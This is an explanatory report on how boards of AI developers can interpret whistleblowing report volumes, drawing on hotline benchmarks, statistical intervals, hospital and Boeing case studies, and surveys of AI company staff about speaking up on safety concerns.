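The developer received 12 reports (k = 12) and wants to know which values of λ, the true yearly average, could plausibly have produced that count. If λ were 6.2, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of receiving 12 or more reports, and if it were 21.0, there would be the same chance of receiving 12 or fewer. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 6 to 21 reports a year, or 0.21 to 0.70 per 100 employees.

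NAVEX's hotline and web median of 1.06 is well outside the interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. ASIC's medians are just inside it, so one year of figures isn't enough to establish that the developer's underlying rate is higher than the typical Australian company's. The European median of 0.50 is well inside it.

The interval is probably too narrow, because reports are not independent. Five engineers may report the same rushed launch, and someone who sees a colleague's concern taken seriously may then report a different one. A manager at the delivery company DPD UK told Safecall that reports regularly spike after major media stories. Such clustering makes yearly totals vary more than the Poisson model predicts.

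Chance explains very little of the variation between organisations. Suppose that every company with 3,000 employees had the same expected rate, equal to NAVEX's median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees. Each would receive about 50 reports in an average year. In four years out of five, the total would fall between about 41 and 59, giving a rate between about 1.4 and 2.0. But the middle 80 per cent of organisations in NAVEX's data have rates from 0.3 to 13.6. Chance affects rates more at smaller organisations, but most of that spread must come from lasting differences, such as the kind of work, how reports are counted, how well staff know the channel, how much goes wrong and whether people feel safe to report it.

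A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in one year's reports. A developer could collect reports for ten years, measure its rate very precisely, and still not know which of those differences explain why its rate differs from the median.

### AI safety concerns have no benchmark

In NAVEX's classification, the category closest to AI safety concerns is product quality and safety. It covers, for example, reports that a product is unsafe for its intended use, puts others at risk of harm or fails to meet industry standards. These made up 0.69 per cent of all reports in 2025.

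At NAVEX's overall median, a company with 3,000 employees would receive 49.5 reports a year. If 0.69 per cent of them concerned product safety, the company would receive 0.34 such reports a year, or about one every three years, so most years would have none.

NAVEX also publishes a median share of 1.85 per cent for this category, which would imply nearly one report a year. That median seems to cover only organisations that received at least one such report, because NAVEX's median share for insider trading is 0.61 per cent, although insider trading accounts for only 0.03 per cent of all reports. The lower estimate is therefore the better guide to a typical client.

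Neither estimate is very informative about an AI developer. In retail or food manufacturing, an unsafe product is often a faulty or contaminated item that most employees did not help design. At an AI developer, a large share of the staff may build, test or study the product, and their concerns may be about harm that a future model could cause. The number of concerns logged also depends on how many are settled in ordinary discussion first, which is what OpenAI prefers.

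If 5 of the developer's 12 reports were AI safety concerns, that would be about 15 times the number expected from NAVEX's data on product safety. It would not mean that the company was unusually dangerous or unusually open. Having no such reports would closely match the expected number, but that would not reassure a director who knows that the company released three major models that year.

Safecall's categories don't help either. In its technology sector, 63 per cent of reports concerned HR matters and none fell under health and safety, which includes contaminated products. A useful benchmark would need several AI developers to count AI safety concerns the same way and pool the totals, perhaps through a neutral body that published only the combined figures.

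### A procedure for comparing report volume

NAVEX tells its clients that there are no correct results in benchmarking, and that a figure outside the normal range in either direction is a reason to look more closely. A board or auditor can apply that advice in this order:

1. **Match the counting rule.** Recount the developer's reports as the benchmark source does. For Safecall's figures, that means only reports that came through an outside provider. If the developer can't separate its reports by channel, it should fix that before making any comparison.
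2. **Match the size.** Divide 10 by the number of employees and multiply by 100 to find the lowest rate at which NAVEX would include the company. If that minimum is close to the developer's own rate or above it, ASIC's size bands are a better guide, with allowance for its Australian sample.
3. **Match the region and sector.** Use the regional median for the company's headquarters. Treat sector rates as rough, and check whether a second source points the same way. A developer that buys a custom report should ask how many organisations it covers and whether the 10-report minimum still applies.
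4. **Report a range.** Give the board the central 80 per cent of the benchmark group as well as the median, along with the Poisson interval around the developer's own count.
5. **Compare the developer with its own past.** Use the same counting rule and the average headcount for each year.

The last comparison, with the company's own earlier years, is usually the most informative, because a company's industry, location and channels vary less from year to year than between companies. It still needs care when numbers are small. If the developer's headcount stays at 3,000, the number of reports would have to more than double next year, from 12 to about 25, or fall to 3, for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

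Quarterly figures are noisier than annual ones. A board that sees an average of three reports a quarter should expect six or more in about one quarter in twelve, even if nothing has changed. Combining three years with 12 reports each gives an interval of about 0.28 to 0.55 reports per 100 employees, roughly half as wide as the interval for one year.

Rapid growth in headcount can hide a change in the reporting rate. If the developer goes from 3,000 to 4,500 employees while reports rise from 12 to 15, the rate falls from 0.40 to 0.33 reports per 100 employees. A drop that small could easily be chance, though the board could still ask whether new staff know that the channel exists. The developer should also track AI safety concerns separately from other reports. There is no outside benchmark for them, so it can only compare them with its own earlier years.

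## Evidence on whether more reports mean a healthier organisation

Compliance specialists often tell boards that a high reporting rate is good news because it means staff trust the channel. A sceptical director might answer that more reports mean more is going wrong. Researchers have tested these views by comparing report volume with separate measures, such as lawsuits, fines, patient deaths and staff surveys.

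### Lawsuits and fines at US companies

The largest study found that companies with more reports later had fewer legal problems. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from NAVEX's hotline software, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They couldn't read what reporters had written, but they could see each report's category and outcome, how much information the reporter gave and how often managers opened it. They treated a system as more actively used if it received more reports, the reports contained more information and managers reviewed them more often.

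They then compared report volume with later government fines and lawsuits. Companies with more reports should later have more of both if volume mainly reflects how much misconduct there is, but fewer if reports let managers fix problems early. According to the published abstract, which gives no percentages, higher volume was associated with fewer and smaller fines and material lawsuits.

The percentages that people usually quote come from a 2018 working version, which covered about 1.2 million reports and more than 900 companies. The authors summarised it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. For each increase of one standard deviation in use of the system, they found:

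| Outcome | Over the next year | Over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ from the average. If use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average would use its system more than about 84 per cent of companies do. The difference in lawsuits is modest. A company that would otherwise have ten pending would have about nine. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives the one-year figures as 3.8 and 9.1 per cent, presumably from a different draft. The larger published study found a result in the same direction, but 6.9 and 20.4 per cent are not its findings.

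The 2018 percentages also reflect more than the number of reports. Stubben and Welch (2018) explained in Harvard Business Review that their measures of use included how detailed each report was and how often managers reviewed it. A company that collected many reports but ignored them would have scored well on only some of these measures.

Even the amount of detail in reports is an uncertain sign of an organisation's health. Welch and Stubben (2020) wrote that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding litigation and fines. Compliance officers told them that some reporters write very little at first to see who responds, then tell the rest in conversation.

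### Whether reporting prevents the lawsuits

Well-run companies may both encourage reports and face fewer lawsuits, without the reports causing the drop in lawsuits. In the 2018 version, the companies that used their reporting systems most tended to be older and more profitable. Companies used their systems less if they had weaker corporate governance, were growing fast, or had accounts with more signs of managers adjusting earnings. Internal Auditor quotes a later draft that also links weak internal controls to lower use.

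Careful management could explain both a high number of reports and a low number of lawsuits, because careful managers may promote the hotline and also make sure that the company obeys the law. In that case, a careless competitor that copied only the hotline campaign would gain little. Stubben and Welch used regression analysis, which can adjust for measured differences between companies, such as profitability, but not for unmeasured ones, such as whether executives listen to bad news.

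Greater use of the system was followed by fewer lawsuits in later years, which fits the idea that reports prevent lawsuits. But good management also lasts for years, so it would produce the same pattern. Companies with active hotlines may also settle complaints privately before anyone sues, in which case lawsuits would fall even if misconduct did not.

Hidden misconduct can't explain the result. A company that frightens its staff into silence may avoid lawsuits for a while because nobody outside finds out. That would lower the number of lawsuits against companies with few reports, yet those companies still had more.

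The study also found no sign that companies with more internal reports had more external ones. This is some evidence against the sceptical director's view, because serious problems should push people to go to regulators too. NAVEX's *Strength in Numbers George Washington University Whistleblowing Research Paper* (2018) makes the stronger claim that active companies had fewer external reports, but NAVEX sells hotlines.

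A report can only prevent a lawsuit if the company acts on it. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019) describes the case of MiMedx, an American medical company. In 2016 two employees reported that it was booking revenue illegally. The company denied this and sued them, and they later sued the company for retaliation. An internal investigation eventually confirmed misconduct, and the company had to correct its accounts. The employees' reports would still have raised the company's reporting rate.

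The mix of reports limits what the study can establish about AI developers. Human resources issues made up 54.9 per cent of the published sample, workplace safety 8.1 per cent and accounting 0.7 per cent. The finding is mostly about companies that receive many reports of harassment, discrimination and breaches of HR policy, and it may not apply to concerns about whether a model is safe to release.

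### What ASIC found about companies' practices

If volume reflects trust, companies that do more to earn trust should receive more reports. ASIC found that they did, but size explains part of the gap between its medians for companies with a web page for whistleblowers (0.32) and without one (0.05). Larger companies had higher rates and were more likely to have a page. Comparing companies of similar size makes this clearer:

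| Employees | Median with a web page | Median without |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.15 (15 companies) | 0.00 (15 companies) |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 0.20 (11) | 0.05 (13) |
| 2,500 to 4,999 | 0.23 (18) | 0.06 (9) |
| 5,000 or more | 0.45 (42) | 0.25 (11) |

Companies with a web page had a higher median than those without one in every size band. Among the largest companies, the median was less than twice as high, compared with more than six times as high across the whole survey.

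Training had a similar pattern. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, the median was 0.45 for those that repeated training regularly, 0.19 for those that trained only new staff and 0.05 for those that gave no training. The last figure must depend on very few companies, because only 8 per cent of the whole survey, about 11 companies, provided no training. Results for office posters were less consistent. In companies with 1,000 to 2,499 employees, the median was 0.64 with posters and 0.11 with neither posters nor regular emails, but in the smallest companies it was zero for both groups.

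ASIC concluded from the training figures that well-informed and confident employees are more likely to speak up. This is plausible, but a survey of one year's practices and disclosures can't prove it. Companies that chose regular training may differ from the rest in many other ways. Disclosures could also lead to the practices, since a company that receives many has more reason to build a web page for them. A web page also logs every report automatically, so it could raise the count even if employees don't speak up more often.

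ASIC found that companies that let an outside provider receive disclosures had higher disclosure rates than those that didn't, but there was little difference once it accounted for which channels each company offered. The rates had differed mainly because companies that hired an outside provider were also more likely to have a web page and a hotline.

Even if web pages do produce more reports, that would not show that the companies became healthier. ASIC didn't compare disclosure rates with later fines, accidents or lawsuits. A developer with several offices could get better evidence by introducing a new channel first at randomly chosen offices, then comparing the number of reports and what investigators find across all of them.

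### Hospital incident reports and patient deaths

Hospitals allow a more direct test because researchers can compare reporting rates with death rates. The National Health Service in England encourages staff to report any event that harmed or could have harmed a patient, even if nobody broke a rule. This makes these reports more like AI safety concerns than most hotline reports are.

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined 18 months of reports from all acute hospitals in England. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better ratings for managing risk. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that staff were also reporting types of incident that other hospitals missed. But reporting rates had no apparent relationship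 with death rates adjusted for the patients each hospital treated.

The system was new then, and low reporting might have hidden a link. Howell, Burns and colleagues repeated the comparison with 399,751 reports from 2011, when hospitals were reporting far more, in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015). The table shows some of the correlations they found with the overall reporting rate. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and a p-value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

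| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Staff think the hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Staff think the hospital tells them about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Staff reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff think the hospital punishes people involved | −0.18 | 0.03 |
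| Staff saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted death rate | −0.01 | 0.91 |

Hospitals had higher reporting rates where staff felt encouraged to report and lower rates where staff expected punishment. The rates had no clear relationship with how often staff had seen an incident. We would expect this pattern if differences in report volume came more from willingness to report than from the number of problems. But the evidence is weak, because even the strongest correlation explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in hospitals' rankings.

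The lack of a link with deaths may also have more than one explanation. Many reports could come from a dangerous hospital where much goes wrong or a careful one where staff report everything, and these effects could cancel out. Death rates are also an imprecise measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak relationship between a hospital's adjusted death rate and its share of avoidable deaths. They nevertheless advise against using reporting rates to assess how safe a hospital is, and their results support that advice.

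Their tables don't support the abstract's further statement that hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims, which would match the finding from US companies. The correlation between reports and claims per bed was −0.15, which was not statistically significant, and adjusting for other factors did not change that. Reports of actual harm were significantly more common where there were more claims. They suggest that staff may document harm when they expect a patient to sue.

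Report volume is a poor guide to safety partly because most incidents are never reported. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the national system picked up only about 5 per cent of the harmful errors recorded in patients' notes. At that rate, 1,000 harmful errors produce 50 reports. If staff started reporting 6 per cent, the same number of errors would produce 60 reports, a rise of a fifth, although the hospital would be no more dangerous. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, mostly because more staff were using the system.

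A change in reporting rules may also increase the number of reports. In June 2010, England made it mandatory to report deaths from safety incidents. According to *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, quarterly reports of such deaths rose by 30 per cent over the next two years. Reports of all incidents rose by 17 per cent, although most of these reports were still voluntary, so the new rule probably accounts for only part of the increase in reported deaths.

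Asking staff directly about safety may be more informative than counting their reports. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, found one study that compared nurses' views of safety culture with deaths. Patients had about 8 per cent lower odds of dying where those views were more positive. This is only one study, and better hospital funding might explain both the more positive views and the lower odds of death.

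### Boeing after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had run an internal channel called Speak Up since 2019 for concerns about safety, quality and compliance. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) reported that submissions in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500 per cent higher than a year earlier. Boeing described the increase as a sign of progress towards a robust reporting culture.

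A Boeing spokesperson quoted in FOX Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (2024) also gave a simpler explanation, that the rise came from the company promoting Speak Up more after the accident. A Boeing vice president likewise attributed the rise to continual encouragement, and said that January and February had brought as many submissions as the whole of 2023 (SupplyChainBrain, 2024).

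Later figures suggest that part of the surge lasted. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts the 2024 total at 3.2 times the 2023 total (220 per cent higher). If the first two months matched all of 2023, the other ten brought 2.2 times the 2023 total. The monthly average therefore fell by more than half after February but was still about 2.6 times the 2023 average. The accident and the campaign seem to have caused a burst of reports, followed by a smaller and more lasting increase.

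Boeing also says that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. If that compares full years, volume rose again in 2025, which is hard to attribute to the first wave of publicity. Boeing had meanwhile changed its reporting channel because staff wanted more confidentiality and more information about how their concerns were handled. Employees who file a report can now follow their case on a private dashboard, and Boeing no longer assigns the report to their direct manager. Those changes could have increased trust, but Boeing was also still training staff to report hazards, so we can't tell from the figures whether trust or training raised the volume.

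Reports to the regulator rose even faster. Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 126 tips about Boeing between 5 January and the end of May 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Greater confidence in Speak Up alone would hardly explain why so many more people went outside the company. News coverage probably encouraged both internal and FAA reports, and some people may have gone to the FAA because they did not trust Boeing.

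Boeing employees also had real problems to report. At a Senate hearing, the Commerce Committee's chair cited news reports that an FAA audit had found 97 cases at Boeing where products did not meet the agency's standards (*FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing*, 2025). An expert panel had also found a disconnect between senior leaders and frontline staff on safety culture. The same day, another senator raised reports that Boeing retaliated against employees who spoke up about safety (Roll Call, 2024).

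After the surge in reports, the FAA still thought Boeing's culture needed to change. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, listed the "maturity" of Speak Up among the things the agency would monitor in his written testimony that September, *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture* (Whitaker, 2024). He said that FAA inspectors were also talking to employees directly, adding inspections and checking Boeing's production data. He told members of Congress that changing the culture would take three to five years and that Boeing was "not where they need to be" (Claims Journal, *FAA Chief Says Boeing Safety Culture Reforms May Take Years*, 2024).

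Boeing has some evidence of improvement that does not depend on report volume. An outside company surveys the employees whom Boeing authorises to carry out certain checks on the FAA's behalf. The share who said someone had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9 per cent in 2022 to 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024. The survey covers only about 900 people, a third of whom didn't answer in 2024, but it measures a problem directly. In Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026), Boeing's safety chief warned against relying solely on dashboards and reports, because difficult information usually comes out first on the factory floor.

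### Trust, trouble or publicity

A rise in reports is most likely to come from publicity when the rise begins with a campaign, a training course or a news story and then fades. Many of the reports will concern events from months or years earlier, because publicity prompts people to raise old worries. These reports may still be valuable. Welch and Stubben point out that the increase in harassment claims during the #MeToo movement in 2017 may have reflected people's willingness to discuss long-standing problems more than a sudden increase in harassment.

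A rise in reports is more likely to indicate trouble than a healthier organisation when the new reports cluster around one team, product or launch, describe recent events and match what auditors or regulators find independently. A simultaneous rise in external reports is a further warning, though after a public accident it may be partly due to news coverage.

Evidence of trust takes longer to collect. An increase caused by greater trust should outlast the campaign and come from many teams, and staff surveys should find that people feel safer reporting while seeing about as many problems as before. A growing share of named reporters would also suggest trust, provided the company hasn't changed which channels it counts. In ASIC's survey, the median rate was 0.75 at companies where no more than a quarter of disclosures were anonymous, and 0.49 at companies where more than three-quarters were.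 Those groups contained only 9 and 12 companies, so the difference is suggestive at best.

Suppose an AI developer that normally receives 3 reports a quarter promotes its hotline after a model causes an incident. It receives 15 reports in the next quarter, 10 of them about events from before the campaign, and then 7 a quarter for a year. Publicity explains most of the spike. The later increase from 12 reports a year to 28 is too large to be explained by chance alone. If 16 of the 28 concern the same model, the board should investigate that model before concluding that the company's culture has improved. If they come from across the company and a staff survey finds less fear of retaliation, greater trust is the more likely explanation.

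NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) notes that reporting has tended to drop in uncertain economic times, including the pandemic, because people feared drawing attention to themselves. A developer whose reports fall after layoffs shouldn't assume that it has fewer problems.

A board also should not set a target for report volume. Managers could meet a target for more reports by advertising the hotline more or logging more routine questions, and a target for fewer by making the hotline harder to find. Welch and Stubben suggest that directors who see volume rise should ask whether the compliance team has enough resources to investigate.

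## Telling a healthy low count from a fearful one

A low count gives a board few reports to examine, and the most important evidence may concern people who never reported anything. It helps to break the count into the steps that produce it:

reports = staff × chance of seeing something reportable × chance of raising it × chance that the company records it

Each chance covers one year and is calculated only for people who reached the previous step. For example, the chance of raising a problem is the share of people who told someone at the company, out of those who saw one. For simplicity, the formula assumes that nobody sees more than one problem a year.

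Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both have 2,000 employees and log 16 reports:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| See something reportable | 2% (40 people) | 10% (200 people) |
| Raise it | 80% (32) | 20% (40) |
| Company records it | 50% (16) | 40% (16) |
| Saw a problem and stayed silent | 8 | 160 |
| Raised a problem that nobody logged | 16 | 24 |

Both companies have a reporting rate of 0.8 per 100 employees, but Birch has twenty times as many people who saw a problem and stayed silent. A benchmark can't distinguish the companies because their size and reporting rate are the same.

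A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. Birch's total would double to 32 if it persuaded twice as many witnesses to speak up, and Alder's would also double to 32 if it had twice as many problems.

### Why a count can be low

The most welcome explanation for a low count is that staff see few problems because few exist. But staff may also miss problems because the company limits what they can see. If a developer restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to a small team, for example, anyone outside that team is less likely to notice a skipped test.

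Few concerns may become reports because managers fix problems early or researchers settle them in open debate. But the share of concerns that gets recorded also falls when a manager listens, does nothing and tells nobody. A developer that samples unlogged concerns each year should therefore also check what happened to them.

Other causes of a low count make people less likely to raise a problem at all. Some people don't know the channel exists or think it is only for fraud and harassment. Others expect the company to ignore them or punish them. These causes need different remedies. A poster campaign may help people who don't know where to go, but it will do little for someone who saw a colleague's report go unanswered.

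Several explanations can apply at once. One team may argue freely about model risks while another, under a different manager, says nothing.

### Companies with no reports

In ASIC's survey, 30 companies received no disclosures. They were 24 of the 54 companies with 2,500 or fewer employees and 6 of the 80 larger ones.

A count of zero is weak evidence of anything at a small company, but it is much more surprising at a large company with a well-publicised channel. A company with 500 employees at the median rate for its size (0.15 reports per 100 employees, among companies with a web page for whistleblowers) would expect 0.75 reports a year. Under the Poisson model, it would have a 47 per cent chance of receiving none. A company with 3,000 employees at the equivalent median of 0.23 would expect about 7 reports, and would receive none only about one year in a thousand. If it had no web page,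 the median for its size would be 0.06, and it would receive none about one year in six.

ASIC cautions that zero disclosures don't always mean a poor culture. Staff may resolve issues early outside the formal channel, or the company's size, structure or work may produce fewer reportable matters. ASIC still encourages companies with few or no disclosures to ask whether staff know about the programme, trust it and can use it easily and safely, and whether the company records disclosures correctly. These questions cover the last two chances in the formula. Many companies could not answer them from their own data, since 58 per cent of those surveyed had not asked employees for feedback on the programme or the speak-up culture in the past year.

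### What AI company insiders say about their channels

The available evidence from AI companies is mostly about how likely employees are to raise a problem. In interviews, many insiders did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. In an anonymous survey by AIWI, one respondent felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI concludes that AI employees suspect a report would be ineffective, or even a trap that could make their working life harder.

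These answers include examples of ignorance, futility and fear, but they don't show how common each is. AIWI doesn't say how many people responded, and people who had a bad experience have more reason to answer than people whose manager fixed the problem quickly. The evidence also predates Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's expanded one, so awareness may have improved at those companies since then.

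Frightened staff may be missing from the evidence too. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* and The Information. AIWI has not named the company. Employees who heard about such a letter might hesitate to fill in AIWI's survey.

AIWI has since developed a longer survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and includes questions meant to screen out people who don't work at these companies. AIWI plans to publish a report. The survey is voluntary, respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies, so even a large response would describe the industry better than any one developer.

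Two other sources offer weak support for this. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent said they feared losing equity. The 82 per cent figure does not measure the share of safety concerns that staff never raised, because an accuracy concern may be trivial and someone who stays quiet in a meeting may tell a manager afterwards. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes the work of doctoral researchers who also blame workplace culture for stopping engineers from acting on such risks. They plan to test this in a larger survey.

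Staff also learn what is safe by watching what happens to colleagues. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who it said had broken company protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers dispute this. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher says he was told he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch founded AIWI, so the article is not neutral. The dispute is about information shared outside the company, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treats people who use its hotline, but colleagues may not draw that distinction. OpenAI's board could compare the number of reports, and the share that were anonymous, before and after the departures.

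### Asking staff what they saw

A staff survey is the most direct check because it can reach people who never reported. It needs only a few questions:

- In the past 12 months, did you see something at work that you thought someone should report?
- Did you raise it, and with whom?
- If you raised it, did anyone deal with it?
- If you didn't raise it, why not?

If problems are rare, few people surveyed will say they saw one. If managers or open debate resolve problems, people will say that they saw one, raised it and were satisfied with the outcome. People who saw a problem and kept quiet can say whether they didn't know where to report it, thought nothing would change or expected to suffer for speaking up.

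Suppose Alder and Birch each survey 400 randomly chosen employees, and everyone answers honestly. About 8 people at Alder will have seen a problem, 2 of whom stayed silent, compared with about 40 at Birch, 32 of whom stayed silent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share who saw a problem are roughly 1 to 4 per cent at Alder and 7 to 13 per cent at Birch, so a single survey would distinguish the two companies even though their logs look identical.

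The survey also gives an estimate of unrecorded concerns. If 10 per cent of Birch's staff saw a problem and 20 per cent of those raised it, staff raised about 40 concerns. The log contains 16, so about 24 are missing.

Fear can distort the survey as well. Suppose Birch sends it to all 2,000 employees, and a quarter of the 160 silent witnesses answer, compared with half of everyone else. The results will contain 40 silent witnesses among 960 responses, or about 4 per cent, when the true figure is 8 per cent. An outside organisation should run the survey and withhold results for small groups, and the board should look at response rates by team. A team with an unusually low response rate may be busy, or its members may doubt that the survey is anonymous.

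### The anonymous share

If people are afraid to report, a larger share of the reports they do make will probably be anonymous. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous in 2025, and the middle 80 per cent of organisations ranged from 12 to 84 per cent. Organisations with 2,500 to 5,999 employees had the highest median.

The share of reports made anonymously is a poor measure of fear by itself. Someone who reports anonymously is worried enough to hide their name but trusts the channel enough to use it. At a company where fear is worse, that person would stay silent, and the anonymous share might fall. The share also depends heavily on the mix of channels, since almost nobody is anonymous in a conversation with a manager.

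Small counts add to the difficulty. If 9 of Birch's 16 reports are anonymous, that is 56 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 30 to 80 per cent. The board would need several years of reports to detect anything but a drastic change.

Differences in anonymity between report topics may be more useful. In NAVEX's pooled data, 41 per cent of harassment reports were anonymous, compared with 18 per cent of reports about product quality and safety. If a developer sees the reverse, with staff giving their names in HR complaints but withholding them when they question a model, the board should ask what makes questioning a model feel more dangerous. It should compare reports made through the same channel, and remember that NAVEX's product reports come largely from industries unlike AI.

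Staff must also believe that their reports will stay anonymous. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* cites press reports that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. The tool reportedly had access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. It was for investigating leaks to the press, but an employee who knew about it might hesitate to type an anonymous report on a company laptop.

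### Whether anonymous reporters come back

Many reporting systems let an anonymous reporter return with a password to read and answer questions. NAVEX measures the share of anonymous reports that the reporter returned to at least once. The median rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 31 per cent in 2025, still below its 2019 peak of 36 per cent. The middle 80 per cent of organisations ranged from 9 to 53 per cent.

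Reporters who don't trust the process may leave a message and never log in again because they expect to be ignored or traced. A low follow-up rate therefore suggests fear or a sense of futility more than a lack of awareness, since these reporters have already found the channel.

Anonymous reporters may fail to reply for reasons other than fear. They may have lost the password, their first message may have contained everything the investigator needed, or the investigator may not have asked them anything. A developer should record how many anonymous reporters received a question and how many of those replied, so that it can exclude cases where there was nothing to answer.

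With 9 anonymous reports and a 31 per cent chance that each reporter returns, there is about a 4 per cent chance that none will and an 18 per cent chance that no more than one will. A year in which nobody returned would therefore be worth investigating, but it would not be unusual for only one person to return.

### Delay between incident and report

People who are afraid may wait to report until they have changed teams, received a bonus or found another job. NAVEX treats a long gap between an incident and its report as a possible sign of fear of retaliation. It calculates each organisation's median gap, then takes the median across organisations. The result was 8 days in 2025, as in the two previous years. Using each organisation's mean instead gives 24 days, because a few very old incidents raise the means.

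The normal delay before a report depends on the subject. The median was 5 days for environment, health and safety, 8 for workplace conduct and 15 for accounting, where problems may take longer to notice. Overall, about one organisation in twelve had a median delay of 60 days or more. A developer in that group should find out why people waited, and its investigators can ask them.

Reporting delays can lengthen as a culture improves. If Birch wins its staff's trust, some of the 160 silent witnesses may come forward with problems from last year, which would raise the median delay. A short median delay doesn't rule out fear, because it leaves out people who never report.

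AI safety concerns often lack a clear incident date because they aren't about a specific event. An engineer may think that a test is too weak, for example, or that a future model will be hard to control. For these reports, the developer can record when the reporter first became worried, but should leave them out of comparisons with NAVEX's 8-day figure.

NAVEX's 10-report minimum applies to all three of these measures, so they are a poor standard for a company where almost nobody speaks up.

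### Teams that never report

A company-wide total can hide a department that files no reports. Fear should produce silence around particular managers, while not knowing how to report is more likely to affect new staff, remote offices or contractors who missed the training. If there are few problems overall, reports should be spread thinly across the company.

When reports are rare, many teams will have none by chance. If Alder has 20 teams of 100 people and receives 16 reports a year, the average is 0.8 reports per team, and about 9 of the 20 teams will have none in a given year even if all are equally willing to speak up. Over three years, the expected number of teams with no reports falls to about 2. At the same rate, a division of 400 people would average nearly 10 reports in three years, so a count of zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

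The board can then check silent teams against other evidence. A silent team is probably fine if it has low turnover and its members mention few problems in surveys, but not if members say they saw problems and auditors have repeatedly had to correct the team's work. Anonymous reporters may not name their team, so the developer should also record which team each report is about.

### Concerns that surface outside first

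If staff trust an internal channel, the board should rarely learn of a serious problem from a regulator, a journalist or someone who has just resigned. When it does, it should check whether anyone had already raised the problem inside the company. If the log contains an earlier report, someone spoke up and the company's response failed. If a manager heard about the problem but the log has no record of it, the company failed to record it. If nobody had raised it, staff may have been afraid, seen no point in speaking up or not known where to go.

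AIWI documented six cases of named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies, and in all six the person tried internal channels before going outside the company. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. A director would want to know whether the company logged questions like his.

AIWI also identified 16 cases in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. AIWI says that in each case the internal channels for the concern were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. But it picked its 22 cases from more than 70, used public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. Concerns that a company resolves quietly rarely become public cases, so readers can't infer from this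 collection what share of concerns internal channels handle well.

Staff sometimes take concerns outside the company more because the internal channel doesn't cover them than because they fear using it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. An internal channel that accepts only misconduct reports would have excluded those risks too. Confidentiality agreements also make a lack of outside disclosures less reassuring, since staff may be keeping quiet for legal reasons.

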